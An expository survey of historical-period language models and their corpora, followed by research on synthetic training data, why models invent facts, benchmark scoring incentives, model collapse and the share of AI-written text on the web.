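The Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków supplied 78.6 percent of the text in the Polish corpus, and 94 percent of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Publishers in Austria-Hungary produced 62 percent of these documents, those in the Russian Empire 23 percent and those in the German Empire 6 percent. Kocur left out the Polish National Library's press collection, the best for the period, because its server blocked access when he collected the corpus in summer 2026.

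This mixture of sources affects how the models spell. Polish had two spellings for words such as "commission", *komisja* and *komisya*. The newer *-cja* spelling accounts for 52 percent of such words in print from the Russian Empire, 24 percent in print from Austria-Hungary, 7 percent in print from the German Empire, and 28 percent in the whole corpus. With neutral prompts, the largest model used *-cja* 27 percent of the time. Two modern Polish models used it more than 95 percent of the time, even when prompted to use the spelling of 1905.

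The historical model therefore seems to reproduce its corpus's proportions, including the excess of text from Austria-Hungary. If all the text had come from the Russian Empire, the corpus's share of *-cja* would have been almost twice as high. But the measurement can't rule out some sharpening, because squaring the corpus's odds would give 14 percent, which is within the margin of error of 12 to 43 percent.

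None of these three projects compares its corpus with census figures or literacy rates, so the selection weights of farm workers, servants and people who couldn't write are unknown. But the characters a model invents give some indication of who is missing. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking Talkie-1930 for its profession, age and where it lived 70 times. The answers overwhelmingly described men, and a surprising number lived in London. Their occupations included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor, which was manual work but still in the printing trade.

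Breen also asked the model 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, although its training text runs to 1930. Post-training may be partly responsible, since the developers taught the model to converse using etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, including one from 1859.

### A cleaning rule that removes numbers

Most of the text in these corpora comes from software that converts scanned pages into words. The software makes many mistakes, particularly with damaged pages, so developers need rules for deleting garbled text. These rules serve the same purpose as the quality filters for web text and can distort a corpus in similar ways.

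One of Kocur's rules applies to every printed line of four or more words. A program deletes the line if fewer than 55 percent of its words are alphabetic. Two invented lines show the effect:

- "In March the price of wheat rose to 9.10" has nine words, eight of them alphabetic. The share is 89 percent, so the line stays.
- "Wheat 8.40 9.10 Rye 6.20 6.75" has six words, two of them alphabetic. The share is 33 percent, so the program deletes it.

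The rule removed about 10 percent of the lines and 12 percent of the text, but 52 percent of the digits, so a digit was only a little over half as likely to survive as the average character. Tables, price lists and dated entries are much rarer in the corpus than in the original print.

This loss matters for a model's picture of society because official figures usually appear in tables, and the prediction view relies on a model learning those figures from its corpus. Such a rule would keep a newspaper's comments on a census but delete much of the census table.

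A filter's threshold can also determine whether an important source stays in the training data. Another of Kocur's rules rejects files with too few common Polish words, to remove text in other languages. A slightly stricter threshold would have discarded 373 files, including Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, which he describes as the densest available source of what a Pole of the time knew.

Rules of this kind can't repair a page if the software has mixed its columns together. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and gave up on nine, mostly because parts of the text were missing or out of order. In the other 11, fewer than 1 percent of the characters were wrong.

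### A demographic report with impossible figures

Kocur prompted his two larger models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase writers of the time used about a province of Austria-Hungary. The 107-million-parameter model continued with a hostile stereotype, while the 349-million-parameter model continued in the style of a demographic report.

That report gave the number of foreign Jews in Galicia as about 700,000. Within three lines, it gave 82,000 as the number of Jews who had once lived in the whole province, with 30 percent of them in the east and 11 percent in the west. That leaves 59 percent unaccounted for. "Once" could refer to an earlier period, but the report didn't date either total, and the percentages still wouldn't add up. The model had learned the style of a statistical report, but its figures were inconsistent.

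A single passage can't establish that the deleted tables led the model to invent figures, and Kocur doesn't connect the two. Language models also invent figures for other reasons, and this model is very small. A fair test would be to train the same model again with the deleted lines restored and compare the figures in many passages.

The prompt also encouraged text of this kind. To see what the model writes without such a prompt, Kocur used 2,577 neutral openings from documents that didn't name any national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12 percent). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. Because the sample is so small, the share of prejudiced texts among the 320 could plausibly be from about 3 to 24 percent.

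Five modern language models labeled 301 continuations using the same written criterion. The share labeled prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 percent depending on the model, so the labels couldn't establish how many of the continuations were prejudiced.

### Testing how well a model represents the past

Even experts can find it hard to recognise authentic historical writing. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two English scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten generated by TimeCapsule. One scholar identified all the generated passages, and the other mistook four for genuine. Each also attributed four or five genuine passages to a machine. One thought an extract from Dickens was machine-written because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the 1990s.

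In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the right answers from historical texts. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. They drew many of the texts at random from Institutional Books, then added texts from neglected perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo.

Each question specifies a context. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education before Macaulay argued for it. A wrong answer comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Both answers come from authentic sources, so a model has to match the writer as well as the period.

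For open models, Underwood and colleagues check whether the model assigns the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also have models write their own answers and use Anthropic's Claude models to judge them. On simpler questions, an answer passes if the judge rates it at least as good as the authentic one.

On harder questions, the judge compares it with several authentic and inferior answers. The researchers turn these comparisons into a strength s for each answer, using the Bradley–Terry model:

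probability that answer i beats answer j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

They then convert the strengths into scores, on a scale where another authentic answer would get 90 on average.

The table shows results for both methods. Scores from one method aren't comparable with those from the other.

| Model | Method | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | Probabilities | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
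| Qwen 2.5 72B | Probabilities | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probabilities | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | Probabilities | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Talkie-1930, chat | Written answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | Written answers | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie-1930 does best when models are scored on the probabilities they give to answers, as one would expect from its training text. Ordinary modern models can do worse than chance on long answers, because they give modern phrasing a higher probability than authentic phrasing. But when models write their own answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does far better than Talkie-1930, even though Astra's training text isn't limited to the past.

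The specified context matters. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Strong models can also imitate the style of a period well. A program that estimates when a text was written dated GPT-6 Astra's answers an average of four years too late, compared with 13 years for Talkie-1930's chat version.

The errors that remain in modern models tend towards caricature, such as too many "thees" and "thous" in nineteenth-century dialogue or exaggeratedly pious women. However, when the reasoning models were given one of their own poor answers and an authentic one, they chose the authentic one 71 to 84 percent of the time.

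Underwood and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different abilities. A good written answer shows that a model can produce at least one suitable passage, perhaps after long reasoning. Good probabilities would show that the model reflects how likely people were to write various things, which historians would need to study changes in manners or opinion. No model has yet scored well enough for that, and even a perfect score would not show how closely published writing matched what most people thought.

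### Evidence about people, publishers or print

*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, the makers of Ranke-4B, says that such models could reconstruct historical "thought worlds" and extend measures of attitudes and beliefs into the past. The project's own description, as summarised by SourcePulse, cautions that the models represent published text, not public opinion, but it also invites readers to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913" who read newspapers, novels and political treatises.

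Even that goes beyond the corpus, which records what writers wrote and publishers printed. Educated readers may have disagreed with much of it. The forum comment *On what data is it trained?*, which quotes the description, raises a different objection, that text from before 1913 includes centuries of older writing, whereas people in 1913 would have given recent events more weight. Talkie-1930's median answer of 1860 suggests that this is a real problem, although the model's post-training makes the cause uncertain.

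Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that such models represent the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation have all shaped those archives. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that distinguishes textual, discursive and population-level claims. For the Polish models, the three might be:

- **Textual:** Polish print of the period often used the spelling *-cya*.
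- **Discursive:** newspapers often discussed Jews as a "question".
- **Population-level:** most Poles thought about Jews in this way.

A historian can check the claim about spelling by counting words in the corpus, and the claim about newspapers by reading them. But they can't establish what most Poles thought from the corpus or a model trained on it. As with Meng's surveys, that would take evidence from outside the dataset, and there were no opinion polls in 1850. Election results could provide some, but only about people who were allowed to vote.

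A high benchmark score doesn't solve this problem. *Success Without Measure* (Devereaux 2026) criticises attempts to measure past people's psychology from surviving texts, because the procedures that make the texts measurable also determine what counts as success. A method can therefore perform well without measuring what it is meant to measure. Underwood and colleagues accept a similar limit for *Chronologic*, since published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience. A model of people chosen at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different benchmark.

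Grigorian and Yaghoobian also treat a model's mistakes as historical evidence. When prompted about a computer, TimeCapsule described an enlarged and infected lung. They suggest that the model connected computers with calculation, then with medical statistics and finally with disease, and that this reveals associations in Victorian thought. But they didn't test this explanation, and the model may simply have produced a fragment of medical text. TimeCapsule also performed poorly in Luo and colleagues' test, where it got none of 394 questions about events before its cut-off fully right.

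### Would correcting the skew falsify the record?

Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately keep the 4.99 to 1 ratio of pronouns and the imperial attitudes in their corpus. In TimeCapsule, "progress" is close to "empire" and "dominion", but in a modern model it is close to "improvement" and "machine". They argue that "to 'fix' this bias would be to falsify the historical record", and that a model that couldn't connect progress with conquest would be useless for studying how Victorians justified their empire. Kocur makes a similar case for leaving prejudice in the Polish models.

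This is a strong argument against deleting offensive passages or training a research model to avoid them. It doesn't apply to a public chatbot, and neither project claims it does. Kocur advises against releasing one without a filter and a clear explanation of what it is.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of the current mixture of sources. TimeCapsule's pronoun ratio depends partly on how many parliamentary papers its makers collected. If, for example, the ratio is 10 to 1 in those papers and 3 to 1 in novels, the makers can change the overall figure by including more novels, and every sentence would still be authentic. Similarly, the Polish corpus is short of newspapers from the National Library because a download was refused, and adding them would make it a better record of Polish print.

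Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that TimeCapsule underrepresents working-class and colonised people and oral traditions, and suggest adding colonial newspapers and pamphlets. Breen proposes using court testimony, parish registers and wills to create more ordinary characters, or post-training a model on the Old Bailey trials.

Such sources are often too small to balance a large corpus. Of the 54 billion tokens in TypewriterLM's text, 39 million come from the Old Bailey. To raise that share from 0.07 to 5 percent, developers would have to repeat each trial about 73 times, and a model is likely to memorise text repeated that often. Court records are also biased, since they describe people accused of crimes or called as witnesses. Many other people left no record of their words, so reweighting cannot add them to the corpus.

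## Models trained on other models' writing

The developers of Talkie-1930 taught it to converse partly by fine-tuning it on conversations with a modern model. Many developers use model-written text, known as synthetic data, on a much larger scale because it is cheap and they can request the kind they want. A model trained on synthetic data can learn to sound like an expert without learning what the expert knows.

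### Imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and many concluded that their copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by making their own copies. They collected conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

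About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70 percent of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This quality surprised the researchers at first, but a test of factual knowledge gave a very different result. The table shows scores on that test, Natural Questions, which covers facts found in Wikipedia.

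| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning on general conversations lowered both models' scores, moving them further from ChatGPT's. Some of the drop may reflect the form of the answers, since the test is scored on short, exact answers and the copies had learned to chat. The scores therefore don't prove that the copies forgot anything, but the copies had clearly not acquired ChatGPT's knowledge.

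The copies had acquired ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT to the same request was also a list 83 percent of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone of LLaMA's answers authoritative 57 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 99 percent of the time after only 20 million tokens of it. In one example, a copy explained how one machine-learning method improves on another. Like ChatGPT, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowdworker without training in the subject could easily miss the error.

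### Why style is easier to copy than facts

Answers about bridges and beetles share the same authoritative tone, so tens of thousands of examples all teach it. A fact about one bridge may appear in only one answer, and learning it doesn't help with questions about other bridges. Gudibande and colleagues also point out that their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus, so it could contain only a small part of what ChatGPT had learned.

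They think fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. This would explain why 6,000 question-and-answer pairs raised the larger LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27, even though such a small set can't cover much of Wikipedia.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers may teach a smaller model to make up facts. Suppose an answer gives the birth year of a composer the smaller model has never encountered. The smaller model can reduce its loss by memorising that year or by learning to answer such questions with a confident year. If it learns the second, it will also tend to give confident years for other composers it doesn't know. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) supports this account, finding that a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's text gave more wrong answers than models fine-tuned on the small model's own text.

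The damage may be partly reversible. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) also finds that models fine-tuned on facts they hadn't already learned are less accurate than models fine-tuned on facts they had. But the difference shrank as the test questions became less like the training data, and adding examples to the prompt could also reduce it. Some of the missing knowledge was apparently still in the model but harder to retrieve.

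### Synthetic textbooks

Microsoft's Phi models use synthetic data from the start of training instead of only at the end. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe making 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, with about 400 billion tokens in total. They selected passages from web pages, books and computer code, and had language models turn them into exercises, discussions and worked problems. Sometimes a model also criticised and revised its own drafts.

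They give good reasons for this. A mathematician may write the answer before the explanation, which is hard for a program that learns by predicting the next word. In a model-written solution, each step follows from the last. Rewriting a fact from a web forum in the style of a chatbot's answer should also make a model more likely to recall it in a chat.

The results were excellent on exams and poor on factual recall. The table below shows Microsoft's own measurements. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPQA of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA of short questions about specific facts.

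| Model | Parameters | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.8 | 56.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 77.9 | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 79.9 | 42.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 86.3 | 49.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 88.1 | 50.6 | 39.4 |

GPT-4o was Phi-4's teacher. The student beat it on graduate-level science and scored less than a tenth as much on specific facts.

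SimpleQA exaggerates the weakness, because Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Before this training, the model scored higher than Qwen 2.5. Phi-4's small size also limits its factual knowledge. A separate experiment gives better evidence about synthetic data. Abdin and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web text and compared them with Phi-3, a model of about the same size trained on both web and synthetic text. The table shows the change in score, in points.

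| Training data | MMLU | Mathematics | Programming | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

A probability exercise doesn't need incidental facts, such as who won a football match in 1974, so both people and models leave them out. Web pages rewritten by models keep more of these facts.

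Phi-4's final mixture took 40 percent of its training tokens from synthetic data, 15 percent from rewritten web pages, 15 percent from ordinary web pages and the rest from code, books and academic text. In short trial runs, a mixture with more ordinary web text and no rewritten pages scored 6.9 points higher on trivia. It did worse on most of the other tests, so its average over all eight was the same as the final mixture's. A developer who looks only at the average can't see how much factual knowledge is lost by choosing one mixture over another.

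### Rare facts and model size

The same separation between skill and knowledge appears in more recent models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used developers' published scores for open models to measure how much models of a given size have improved over time. On GPQA, the gain was about 2 points a month, so a model released today would score about 24 points higher than a year-old model of the same size. On MMLU, the gain was 0.6 points a month. On SimpleQA, it was 0.03 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, though only ten models had published scores.

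Li's explanation starts with the space a fact takes up. A method for solving equations works on any number of equations, and developers can find more compact ways for a model to learn it. But the year a museum opened can't be worked out from anything else. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. Earlier research that Li cites estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with fewer parameters has room for fewer facts.

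To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. After removing ambiguous questions, 1,311 remained. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the results fitted

accuracy = constant + 15.9 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

where accuracy is in percentage points. Ten times as many parameters therefore add 15.9 points, and doubling the number adds about 5. This formula accounts for 91 percent of the variation between models.

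The way Li sorted the questions favours this result. Li put a question in a level if that level's reference model could answer it and the next smaller one could not, and dropped most questions that smaller models got right and larger ones got wrong. But scores on SimpleQA, which Li didn't design, also followed model size closely.

Newer models were hardly more accurate on factual questions than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month after adjusting for size, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.33. The top of that range would be about 4 points a year, so slow progress is possible. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, but didn't help on the hardest questions. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact only if it has already learned it.

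Whether a fact fits into a model's limited space depends on how often people write it down. For the best-known places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47 percent. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. This is another example of reporting bias, which also affects what models learn about people. Among computer scientists with similar numbers of citations, models recognised 45 percent of those with distinctive names and 23 percent of those with common East Asian names. When several people share a name, models probably have more trouble learning about any of them, although Li couldn't rule out other causes.

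### Why models invent missing facts

When a model lacks a fact, it can still predict what kind of words should come next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A base model produces such answers even if its training went perfectly. Writers nearly always put a date after "was born on". If the corpus gives no clue to which date, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each day a probability of 1 in 365. When it generates text, it draws one day at random, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and states it as plainly as a date that appears often in the corpus.

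Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this must happen from the facts that appear only once in the corpus. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If so many people turned up only once, many others must not have turned up at all. Turing's estimate is that about 20 percent of the next statements from the same source would be about people missing from the first 1,000. A base model that gives birthdays as readily as the writers did will therefore have to guess about 20 percent of the time.

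The exact result covers facts that follow no pattern. For birthdays, with N training examples of which a share s are facts seen once, it says that with at least 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and next-word training keeps it small. If s is 20 percent, δ is zero and there are 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18 percent. With fewer examples, this bound is weaker.

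The number of people mentioned once in the corpus only indicates how many others are missing from it. The model doesn't necessarily get the birthdays of people mentioned once wrong, because those birthdays are in the corpus and a large model may remember them.

The theorem leaves some well-known errors unexplained. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for next-word training to cause errors about facts that appear more than once. It gave the example of references to books and articles, which models were notorious for inventing. Limited storage is one likely cause of such errors. In Li's results, models failed to recall facts that probably appear many times on the web, such as the years famous bridges opened.

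The result also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never invent anything if it answered a fixed list of questions and responded "I don't know" to all others. Post-training could move a model toward this behavior by making it match the corpus less closely, because people in the corpus seldom write that they don't know something.

### Tests that reward guessing

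Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because of how developers test them. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores slightly higher on average than admitting ignorance.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

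p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would expect to lose a point by answering, whereas on an ordinary test it would expect to gain 0.8. The review shows that developers have an incentive to make models guess, but it doesn't measure how much guessing this incentive causes.

Some newer models guess much less. When GPT-4.1 and its smaller version didn't answer correctly on the hardest three levels of Li's test, they gave a wrong answer 98 to 99 percent of the time. The smallest GPT-5 models did so 3 to 4 percent of the time and otherwise declined to answer. Claude models averaged 11 percent, and Google's small Gemma models ranged from 89 to 97 percent. Developers can therefore do much to change how often models confidently invent answers.

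However, declining more questions can lower a model's accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent of the questions on one difficult level, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 72.6 to 51.1 percent. Li thinks the newer model probably still knew many of the answers, but the test can't confirm this. Microsoft made a similar trade-off with Phi-4, accepting a lower SimpleQA score in return for fewer invented answers.

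Li's test has the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticise, since it gives zero for both a wrong answer and a refusal. An earlier version penalised wrong answers, but Li removed the penalty after an outside check found that estimates of the leading models' sizes depended heavily on it. Scoring refusals and wrong answers the same makes sense for measuring stored knowledge, but a developer who trained a model to score well on this test would be training it to guess.

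Error rates also varied with the kind of question. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1 percent of those about capitals. Any four-digit number looks like a plausible year, so a model has no cue that its answer is wrong.

Invented facts may also pass from one model to another. Li counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to rare-fact questions that both had answered wrongly. The median rate for models from different companies was zero, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen-Max between 36 and 50 percent of the time. Li suggests that ERNIE's training data included text by several other models. That is plausible, although two models could also have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

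### How repeated training loses variety

If models learn from text by earlier models, which learned from text by still earlier ones, small losses can add up. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, instead of a language model:

1. Measure the heights of n people.
2. Calculate the average and the variance of the measurements, and draw the matching bell curve.
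3. Generate n new heights at random from that curve.
4. Go back to the second step, using only the generated heights.

Let μ be the true average and σ² the true variance. The variance of a sample is the average squared distance from the sample's own average, and this is always a little too small, because the sample's average lies in the middle of the sample even when μ does not:

average of (x − sample average)² = average of (x − μ)² − (sample average − μ)²

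The first term on the right has an expected value of σ². The second has an expected value of σ²/n, the usual squared error of an average of n measurements. The expected variance after one round is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n), and after k rounds it is

σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

| Sample size | Expected variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

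A typical run loses more variance than the average. With samples of 100, half of all runs end with less than about 13 percent of the original variance, but a few happen to keep much more and raise the average to 37 percent.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction for this bias, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent the collapse. If the variance falls by half in one round and rises by half in the next, it ends up at 75 percent of where it started, so random ups and downs reduce it over time. With the correction and samples of 100, a typical run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that with this correction the variance eventually goes to zero, while the curve's expected distance from the original grows without limit. *Rate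 of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves the same result for the variance with samples of three or more.

The rarest cases disappear first. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die ten times without getting a 2. A new die based on those rolls would have no 2, so no later roll could produce one. Similarly, a group that makes up 1 percent of a population has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 people. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events in a corpus often concern marginalised groups, so fairness depends on keeping those events.

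### The experiment with jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training on model-written text using OPT-125m, a very small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each 64-token passage for another 64 tokens. They trained the next model on these continuations, and so on for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles (lower is better). When they kept none of the original text, later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When they included a random 10 percent of the original text in each generation's training, the increase was minor.

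The researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. The ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Besides small samples, the way the researchers generated text was probably also a cause. They used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing words at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods shift the output toward likely text even if the model matches its training data perfectly. When the researchers discouraged repetition, the results got worse, with perplexity about twice as high.

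Sharpening is likely to matter more than sample size for a real corpus. As the table above shows, a sample of a million loses almost nothing in 100 rounds, and a corpus has trillions of tokens. But sharpening compounds however large the corpus is. In the invented country, 75 percent of the people in the text belong to group A. Suppose each model raises the odds of A to the power of 1.1, so the first model increases A's share only to 77 percent. If every new model learns entirely from the previous one's output, A's share reaches almost 95 percent after ten rounds.

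### Does keeping human text prevent collapse?

Developers keep older web data when they train new models, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested whether keeping earlier data prevents collapse. Models tended to collapse when each generation's synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original data and all the earlier synthetic text. This held for several kinds and sizes of model.

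The bell curve shows why adding is so much safer. If every round adds n generated heights to the pile and fits the curve to the whole pile, round j multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(n × j²)

Each round then does much less damage than the one before, because the pile of data is larger and its average moves less. With n = 100, the expected variance never falls below 98 percent of the original, no matter how many rounds follow.

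Other researchers are less optimistic. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that models trained only on synthetic data can't avoid collapse, and that mixing in real data prevents it only if the synthetic share stays below a limit. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) finds that even a small amount of clean data helps. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persists in mixed data and another that argues accumulating data only delays it.

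The researchers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the errors. Random sampling errors become less harmful as the data accumulate, but a consistent bias doesn't cancel out. If the developers in the invented country add each model's output to the earlier text instead of replacing it, A's share after ten rounds is 79 percent instead of 95. It keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because A's share is slightly higher in each new batch than in the accumulated text. The original human text was already 75 percent A when the true share was 50, so keeping it preserves that corpus's distortions as well as its variety.

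*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise lists accumulating real data and keeping its share high among the ways to limit collapse. Phi-4 shows that synthetic data need not ruin a model. Its developers chose human-written source material carefully, checked code by running it and kept some ordinary web text. In most experiments on collapse, by contrast, models learn from unselected output.

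### How much of the web is model-written

Estimates of how much online text is written by models differ because researchers count different things. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on English pages from Common Crawl, the archive that supplies most training corpora. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. The program also flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so roughly a tenth of the 2026 detections may be mistakes.

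Many of the pages in the sample are old, but among those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. That figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 percent of pages give a publication date, and Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, says the dated pages aren't a random selection. Similarly, a study of sites in the Internet Archive found that about 35 percent of newly published websites were fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

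The share is higher for articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite analyzed 55,400 English articles and list-style posts. Models had written most of the text in 36 percent of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. Many people now edit a model's draft or have a model edit theirs, so the line between human and model writing is blurred.

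Model-written text is also spread unevenly across websites. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues' program flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Government sites, which publish many official statistics, have therefore changed much less than commercial sites, where a model is more likely to pick up everyday descriptions of nurses or weddings.

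Developers can still use crawls from before November 2022, which contain almost no text by chatbots, but those crawls don't cover later events. For anything recent, developers have to rely on new pages, and models have written a third to a half of those.
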